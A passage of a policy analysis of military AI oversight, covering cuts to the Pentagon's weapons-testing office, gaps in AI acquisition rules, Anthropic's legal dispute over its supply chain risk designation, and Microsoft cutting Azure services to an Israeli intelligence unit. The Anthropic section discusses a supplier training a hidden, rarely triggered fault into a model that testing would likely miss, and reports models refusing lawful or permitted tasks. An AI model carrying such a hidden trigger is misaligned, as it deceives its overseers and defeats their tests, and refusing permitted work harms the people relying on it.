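DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had to cover more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. Electronic warfare was one field where expertise had run short. The officers thought the cuts raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. They are the people best placed to know what they no longer have time to read, though losing most of their office's staff may have affected their judgment, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such shortfalls.

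The loss of senior posts also reduced the office's standing with the services. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which gave them roughly the rank of a two-star general in disputes with the services. Military Times reports that lower-ranking action officers have taken on the deputies' roles alongside their own jobs. Testers who find a serious flaw now have to raise it with generals from a position several levels lower than the deputies held.

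IDA managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and when its contract work stopped, DOT&E's staff lost access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they could do classified work. Relying on a nonprofit with nothing to sell had still left the office dependent on a contractor for its own test results. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon should have its own data store.

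They also raised the question of programs that may never come under DOT&E's oversight. The law that lists DOT&E's duties does not explicitly mention the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding prototypes and new equipment quickly. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts. Its staff worried that the services could use this route and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational tests. This concern also applies to AI, since the Pentagon buys much of it through prototype agreements.

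### Why the Pentagon made the cuts

Hegseth justified the cuts by writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best weapons, Breaking Defense reports, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. His argument about duplication has some merit, because a weapon may go through contractor, developmental and service-run operational tests before DOT&E reviews the results. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes.

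In November 2025 Hegseth put the argument for speed more bluntly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A soldier facing a new kind of drone today may be safer with an imperfect defense now than with a well-tested one in five years. That trade is reasonable if commanders know the defense's flaws. Independent testing is one of the main ways they find out, and an undocumented flaw adds to operational risk as well as acquisition risk.

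LaPlante doubted that the services' own testers could fill the gap. He said the Air Force's testing center might not have the clout to get a problem fixed, whereas the press and Congress noticed when DOT&E described one in its annual report. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both armed services committees have since complained that all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from DOT&E's website by July 31, 2026. They also asked for the analysis behind the reorganization and the projected savings. POGO has found that many of the documents remain online to anyone with the exact address, though the link to the current oversight list requires a government access card.

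Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that she saw the cuts as a signal to adopt AI faster "without the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s". The cuts fit Hegseth's wider push for speed, but they applied as much to testing ships and missiles as to testing AI.

### Who still works on testing AI

DOT&E still oversees AI testing in the programs on its list. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, then performing the duties of the director, wrote that the Pentagon needs better test facilities for AI and for imitating enemy weapons that use it. He also wanted testers to measure operators' fatigue and frustration as AI spreads through their systems. But DOT&E has lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and GAO's table of posts shows no separate group for AI.

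The annual report also has no entry for Maven Smart System among its department-wide or Army programs. It covers a year when Maven was not yet a program of record, so later editions may include it.

Quade plans to rely more on evidence from companies. He wrote that testers must "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and that DOT&E will try to use data from every stage, including contractors' own trials. This could save a lot of time by avoiding duplicate trials, but it also makes the raw data more important, because testers who get only a summary cannot look for failures the contractor left out. Quade insisted that his office had kept its objectivity and independence.

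CDAO mainly contributes advice. In May 2024, three months after it hired Scale, CDAO (2024) published frameworks for testing AI-enabled systems, which help program offices write a test strategy, choose measures suited to AI and map the conditions in which a model works. CDAO also buys AI and has to promote its use, so it is not an independent assessor. *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's research and engineering office took on new authority over AI in August 2025, apparently including authority over CDAO. That office also has the job of speeding up AI adoption.

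### What a program office would find in the rules

The scenario study by Lugo and Davis gives the best indication of how far CDAO's advice reaches. They used policy scenario analysis, which applies real rules to an imaginary program to find gaps in the rules. They took their Targeting AI program and their ordinary flight-planning program through the same planning steps, so any difference in the results should come from the AI.

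They chose their five areas of guidance from an initial list of ten. For each, they noted which documents the program office had to write and what those documents had to contain. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct mandate, assigned a role, set a trigger for a decision or required specific content. They rated it "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing meaningful.

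Testing was rated "explicit" only because of CDAO's guidance, which covers how to set a pass mark for a system whose results vary and how to find the conditions in which it stops working. The Pentagon's core instructions require a test strategy but include little on either subject. A program office that doesn't find CDAO's guidance may test a targeting model as if it were ordinary software.

The four areas rated "partial" had two kinds of gap. For data and cybersecurity, the rules did not require enough detail in the planning documents. An office could protect its training data from theft without recording where the data came from, how well people had labeled it, or which version went into which model. For updates and human oversight, the rules lacked clear decision points. No rule set how far accuracy could fall before the model had to be retrained, and an office did not have to show, before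 development began, that a person could override the tool.

Lugo and Davis did find useful material on updates in M-25-22, a White House memo on buying AI. The memo supports contract terms for independent evaluation, test data that the agency controls, and standards that a new version must meet before anyone uses it. But again, the office has to know that the memo exists, or it may approve a major change to a model as a routine software update.

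The study recommends a separate branch of the software pathway for AI, with required documents on training data and fixed triggers for retraining, rollback and renewed authorization. It also recommends that the Pentagon collect lessons from individual programs at set review points so that offices can use each other's solutions. The study covers planning for specialized systems such as targeting tools, and it warns that the findings may apply less well to office chatbots like those on GenAI.mil.

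In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that programs involve testers in their acquisition strategies and test in repeated cycles. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and disagreed with one. According to the congressional letter, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026.

Until the rules improve, much depends on who works in each program office. An office could write its own plan for catching a decline in accuracy, with measures, limits and a way to restore the previous version. But as Lugo and Davis point out, the government has to know to ask for this. If it doesn't, the office will probably use whatever approach the contractor proposes.

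## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers security, and it can bar the supplier from defense work. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon acted under two laws, and two federal courts reached opposite results. The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts.

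### Two limits and a deadline

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not treat those prohibitions as a danger at the time. Its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

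In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, from December to early March.

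Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He told Michael in January that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

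Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defense. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

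### The directives and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial activity.

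The formal designations followed on March 3. One rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from national security systems. The other rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged both on March 9, suing over the first in San Francisco and taking the second to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Vincent reports that Michael, speaking at a September conference, described the D.C. Circuit as the only court that hears such cases.

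The Pentagon's analysis in the San Francisco case was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if the company felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael did it instead, while negotiating the contract, and said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job. He may well have known more about AI than the intelligence office did, but he had a stake in the outcome, as a developer does when it tests its own system. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

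Michael cited two episodes as grounds for distrust. In the first, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. This is thin evidence, because Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. In the second, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. That would be more serious, because no commander could work that way in combat. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

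### What a supplier can change after delivery

A company can limit the use of its model through a contract, a filter or training, and each works differently once the model is on a classified network.

Anthropic's two limits were in the contract, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If a unit had ignored the limits, it would have broken the contract, and Anthropic might never have found out.

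A filter is separate from the model, so whoever runs it can adjust it without retraining the model. In the commercial version of Claude, such filters can sometimes intervene during use. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

Developers can put a limit into a model's weights by training the model until it tends to decline certain requests. That tendency remains wherever the model runs, including on a network with no link to the developer. Deleting a clause from the contract does not remove it, and the customer usually has no setting to turn it off. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. The refusals could have come from training or from filters. Anthropic worked with its partners and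 the government to fix the problem.

Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends when it hands over the model. After that the model is static, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch a model like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Before installation, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the new model on prompts that imitate its intended work and compare the answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not conduct or supervise these tests. Most of this comes from a sworn declaration by the head of public sector at Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute, but the government offered no evidence against it and used his description of the testing in its own argument.

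Suppliers have more control when they also run the computers. Microsoft could cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit because the services ran on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI signed a classified-network deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the same day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI says that it runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud and keeps full discretion over the filters. If so, it kept more power to interfere during an operation than Anthropic did.

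Anthropic could still tamper with a future version before delivering it. If it trained the model to refuse certain tasks openly, testers would find out as soon as they tried those tasks, but a hidden fault triggered only by rare prompts would be much harder to find. If one prompt in 100,000 triggered it, a random test of 3,000 prompts would have only about a 3 percent chance of including one. The Pentagon's worry is therefore technically sound, but it applies to any supplier whose training the Pentagon cannot inspect. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the government could trust the company.

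### Judge Lin's ruling

On March 26 Lin issued an injunction blocking both directives and the § 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she called it an "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government makes an American company a potential saboteur. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read these words as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. When Congress passed the law in 2010, it was worried about malicious code and counterfeit parts in a global supply chain. Hegseth also had to decide whether milder measures would do and explain his reasoning to congressional committees, but he only asserted that none were available.

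Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same without them. Lin pointed to Hegseth's post, which accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and to the complaints about the press in Michael's memo.

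The government's best reply was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when Anthropic refused their terms. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without raising any security concern. She added that, according to a later government filing, the Pentagon would have feared tampering whatever the contract said, so signing would not have protected Anthropic. This second answer is less convincing, because Hegseth had offered on February 24 to spare Anthropic if it signed, and a legal argument made months later is weak evidence of what he would have done.

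She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her example of the Defense Production Act is somewhat weaker evidence than she suggested, since a buyer has most to fear from an untrustworthy supplier that it can't do without. Michael's friendly email is harder to reconcile with such a fear, as are the talks White House officials held with Anthropic in April about working together on Mythos, the company's newer model with strong cybersecurity skills.

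Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, provided it did so lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

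On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for it. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude.

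By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

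The case depended largely on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in § 4713. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That reading makes the supplier's motive irrelevant, and the majority said it had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

The majority has a point, because a model that refuses a lawful task can leave a soldier without needed help, even if its maker's motives are good. But every developer controls how its models are trained, so every developer seems to meet this definition. In practice, the main limit on the power would be the Secretary's judgment about which companies to trust. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that a law against hostile foreign actors now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The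 Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary probably omits a "not", since that would be an odd ground for dissent. Anthropic cites her opinion in its request for a rehearing.

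### Why both rulings can stand

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Deciding words | "adversary", "sabotage", "subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Control of the model after deployment | Anthropic has none | The government dropped the claim; control over training and updates was enough |
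| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Serious enough to help invalidate the designation | Harmless, because they would not have changed the decision |
| Retaliation for speech | Proven | Rejected |

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, so Anthropic can meet one definition but not the other. The Associated Press reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

That does not explain the last two rows, since both courts apply the same Constitution. The courts may differ partly because Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by defense contractors, which are much harder to justify than excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own work. Still, the same Secretary issued both designations on the same day over the same conduct, and the two courts disagree about whether Anthropic's speech was the reason.

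Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority in Anthropic's case also disagree about fair process. In August the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a company it had labeled a Chinese military company, and let it respond before the label became final. The court refused to presume that a response would have made no difference. Lin relied on that decision, but the majority accepted that the Pentagon could act immediately on urgent security grounds. Anthropic says the majority's position conflicts with the circuit's precedents, which may be its best argument for a rehearing.

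On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

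Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

### Moving classified work off Claude

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts. That period ended on September 1. Vincent reports that on September 10 Michael said the move of classified work was about 90 percent complete and he expected to finish by the end of the month; Maven had already switched.

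Michael gave no figure for the cost. He said the change had "been great", that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than either. But he is a party to the dispute, and users' preferences are not evidence of accuracy. The Pentagon also had to establish anew that each replacement was fit for the job.

The dispute created extra work for contractors. A law firm's alert on Mondaq describes companies certifying that they did not use Claude, rebuilding internal tools around other models, and removing it from code generation, document review and proposal drafting. The effects extended beyond defense work, with one of Anthropic's partners switching to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

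In a forecast made for the court case, Anthropic told Lin that full enforcement would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government replied that the company was still growing fast, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting Anthropic at the time.

Contractors also had trouble finding out what the law required. After Lin's August ruling, the alert on Mondaq described the designation as "no longer in effect", but the § 4713 designation had been in force since March. In November Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned that government contractors relying on Claude risked breaching their contracts and losing service.

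### Who should decide

The Pentagon holds that an elected government should decide how the country uses force. Anthropic accepts this, and Amodei acknowledged in his February statement that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not to private companies. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might object to a supplier that refused to help defend an ally.

The principle is a good reason to buy from another company, as the Pentagon did within months, but a poor reason to forbid a boot maker to use Claude. Congress, which is also elected, required the Secretary to consider milder measures before using § 3252. Hegseth also overstated Anthropic's power when he accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. The company could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with a model it had already delivered, and could only refuse to supply the next one or go to court.

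Anthropic's principle is that a maker may refuse uses for which it judges its product unfit. This is ordinary engineering practice, as when a crane's maker sets its maximum load. The principle suits the limit on autonomous weapons well, because Amodei was making a claim about reliability that testers could have checked. But Lin's account of the negotiations contains no error rates or independent assessment. The two sides argued about who had the right to decide, and did not establish how often Claude would pick the wrong target.

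The surveillance limit fits the principle less well. Anthropic had a technical concern that Claude might gather too much, but it objected mainly to surveillance that the law allows. A model that watched Americans with perfect accuracy would presumably worry the company more. Anthropic is entitled to refuse a sale for that reason, but it has no special expertise on what surveillance the law should allow, and the Pentagon can fairly say that lawmakers should settle the question. Until they do, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks available, though a weak one when competitors will accept the work.

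A better contract could have treated the two limits separately. It could have barred the use of Claude in autonomous weapons until Claude passed a specified test, run by someone other than Anthropic or the command that wanted the weapon. For surveillance, it could have included an explicit clause or left the work to a different supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also discourage suppliers from being candid. Katsas used Anthropic's own description of its restrictions as evidence against the company, which gives other AI companies a new reason to keep quiet about what their models should not do. That kind of silence did great harm on the Nimrod, when BAE Systems did not disclose the hazards it had left open.

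## Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli intelligence unit

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft told its employees that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and seven weeks earlier journalists had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

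Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could enforce its terms by turning the service off. But it first had to find out how the unit was using the service, which was difficult because it had promised customers not to look at their data.

### What the unit stored

Most of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the Guardian and two outlets in Israel, published in August 2025. +972 Magazine's version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customized area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. By early 2022 Microsoft and unit engineers were in daily contact to build it.

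The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it had defined as suspects, while Azure let it keep the calls of millions. Officers could then go back to calls recorded before a person became a suspect. The unit's stated ambition was to store "a million calls an hour". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the unit reportedly also used Azure to transcribe and translate what it collected, and could compare the results with the output of Israeli AI targeting systems.

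The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of Israeli units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so some of this data probably belonged to units other than the intelligence unit. Observador's *Microsoft corta acesso do exército israelita a tecnologia usada para vigiar chamadas* (2025), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, puts the archive of intercepted communications at about 8,000 terabytes, or roughly 70 percent of the data held in the Netherlands.

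Three Israeli intelligence sources told the journalists that officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. All of these accounts are anonymous, and the investigation does not link any specific recording to a specific strike or foiled attack.

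The sources said Sariel went to Microsoft because military servers could not hold so much data. But others in the unit disliked keeping sensitive material abroad, and one person familiar with the project said that moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. If that is right, the unit could have bought the capacity itself, and Sariel's enthusiasm for the cloud mattered as much as any shortage. Microsoft had a financial reason to agree, since it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

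### The review that found no breach

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. After protests by employees, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. Its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. The statement appears to have been the company's first public acknowledgment of its deep involvement in the war, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

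Microsoft admitted in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. It also pointed out that armed forces usually run surveillance on their own software or on software from defense firms. However, a military can run its own surveillance program on rented storage.

The interviews may also have failed. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis from the human rights institute IHRB, concludes that the first review cleared Microsoft "partly because those who knew most told the least". Some of the engineers on the project were veterans of Unit 8200. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but could easily figure it out because they knew that it was audio and that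 the unit had run out of space for it.

Microsoft's spokesperson replied that the company had never known about the surveillance, that its work with the unit was based on cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. Both accounts could be true, because staff at headquarters may not have known what employees in Israel had guessed.

The Israeli military first said that it worked with companies under "regulated and legally supervised agreements" and in accordance with international law. After publication, in a second statement to +972 Magazine, it denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that its sales to the ministry included Azure cloud services.

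### The second review and the cutoff

On August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the new allegations with technical help from a consulting firm. Six weeks later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the first results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

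Some reports overstated how certain the finding was. The Financial Express' *Microsoft cuts Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), a wire story, said the review had determined that the unit was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith did not claim that. He had evidence consistent with the allegation and acted on it without establishing what was in the files.

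Microsoft completed the inquiry in June 2026. The company had promised to publish the factual findings, but its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* gives them only a few sentences, and they are the same as in September. Microsoft says it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. The company does not disclose the ministry's answer or offer anything to the people whose calls the unit may have recorded.

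### What a cloud supplier can see

A cloud supplier has to measure what its customers use in order to bill them, so it knows how much data each customer stores, in which country, and which AI services the customer runs. It can also consult its own contracts, emails and staff. Covington's lawyers worked from such sources and did not open the ministry's files.

Records like these can raise suspicion but seldom establish what a customer used the services for. Thousands of terabytes of audio sent through transcription and translation tools would look odd for a ministry's personnel department. But the audio could be foreign military communications, which Microsoft's ban on surveillance of civilians would not cover. Distinguishing them from civilian communications would require the content itself or someone who knew it.

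Microsoft had good reason to refuse to read its customer's files. Hospitals, banks and other governments keep secrets on the same platform, and they could justifiably leave if Microsoft read a customer's files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But the refusal left Microsoft dependent on outsiders to enforce its terms, and without the leaks the first review's conclusion would probably still stand. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

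A supplier that promises to police military use is therefore mostly promising to act if someone else produces evidence of misuse. The promise is even weaker when the customer runs the software on its own computers, because the supplier may not have usage records. A military that wants to avoid scrutiny can move its sensitive work to its own servers and use the supplier's for the rest.

Staff who work beside the customer could fill some of the gap, and OpenAI counts its engineers inside the US military as a safeguard. The Israeli case warns against relying on such staff, because employees who need a security clearance may have a legal duty to the customer not to tell their own headquarters what they see. Microsoft is now reviewing how it oversees clearances in some countries outside the United States, which suggests that it was worried about this, though it does not say that a clearance kept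 anyone silent in Israel.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the country manager of its Israeli subsidiary, was leaving. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that investigators from headquarters had summoned him over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took charge temporarily. Neither Haimovich nor Microsoft has confirmed that account. The only explanation in a report carried by ArcaMax is the company's statement that he would start "a new professional path". The National (2026) reports that No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by former employees, accused Microsoft of trying to cover up its actions.

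Microsoft has announced five changes since the inquiry:

- stricter review of national security work before it signs a contract
- the review of security clearances
- periodic checks on whether a project or the political situation has changed
- better guidance for employees
- a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously

The first of the five is probably the most useful, because a supplier has the most power to ask what a system is for before the customer depends on it. None of them would let Microsoft see what a customer stores. A security-cleared auditor acceptable to both sides could sample the files and tell Microsoft only whether the customer had broken its terms. An intelligence service would have little reason to agree to that if a competing supplier asked for less.

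### The terms of Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon had reportedly asked for much less. In 2021 Israel awarded them Project Nimbus, a government cloud contract for which Microsoft had also competed. They agreed to set up data centers in Israel, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators.

In October 2025 the same three news organizations reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalized version of Israel's contract with Google and Amazon. The contract prohibits the two companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, according to the article as reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians, a campaign group. Globes reports a belief that the companies' agreements also make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. Microsoft had kept its standard terms, which gave it the right to stop providing services.

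Another reported clause applies when a foreign court orders a cloud company to hand over Israel's data and forbids it to tell Israel. Under the leaked terms, the company would then send Israel a payment whose amount encodes the telephone dialing code of the court's country. The republished article in The Wire gives the examples of 1,000 shekels for the United States (code 1) and 3,900 for Italy (code 39). The Jerusalem Post describes the arrangement as a special reporting mechanism that both companies agreed to.

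Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law, +972 Magazine reports. Unit 8200 stored its archive in the Netherlands anyway. Microsoft eventually cut the service under the company's own terms, without a court order.

Israel's case for the Nimbus terms, much like the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is that a state at war cannot let a foreign company decide which of its systems keep running. But the terms also remove one of the few outside checks on how the military uses the technology. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that Google and Amazon can no longer claim that meaningful action is impossible, since Microsoft suspended services and survived. Google and Amazon are technically able to suspend services because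 they run the computers. But if the leaked terms are accurate, doing so would breach their contract, whereas Microsoft was enforcing its own.

### What the cutoff achieved

The archive was probably gone before Microsoft acted. Observador reports that the Israeli military moved all of it out of the Netherlands in early August, shortly after the investigation appeared and more than six weeks before the cutoff. Moving 8,000 terabytes in ten days would require a steady transfer rate of 74 gigabits per second. That rate is feasible between large data centers, but such a fast move suggests that the unit already had somewhere to put the data.

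The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer the archive to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, according to GeekWire. Microsoft repeats the reported plan in its final summary but qualifies it with "apparently", and nobody has publicly confirmed that the data reached Amazon.

There is no public evidence that the cutoff ended or reduced the surveillance. Software built around one supplier's products is harder to move than recordings, so the unit may have lost time rebuilding tools that depended on Microsoft's AI services. An interruption could have led to Israeli deaths if the archive helped prevent attacks, and could have prevented Palestinian deaths if the archive fed bad targeting decisions. The available accounts don't include enough information to judge either effect.

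The cutoff had a limited effect, but it did stop Microsoft from supplying something it had promised not to supply. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but wanted Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. Globes reports that the company later examined other units' use of its systems.

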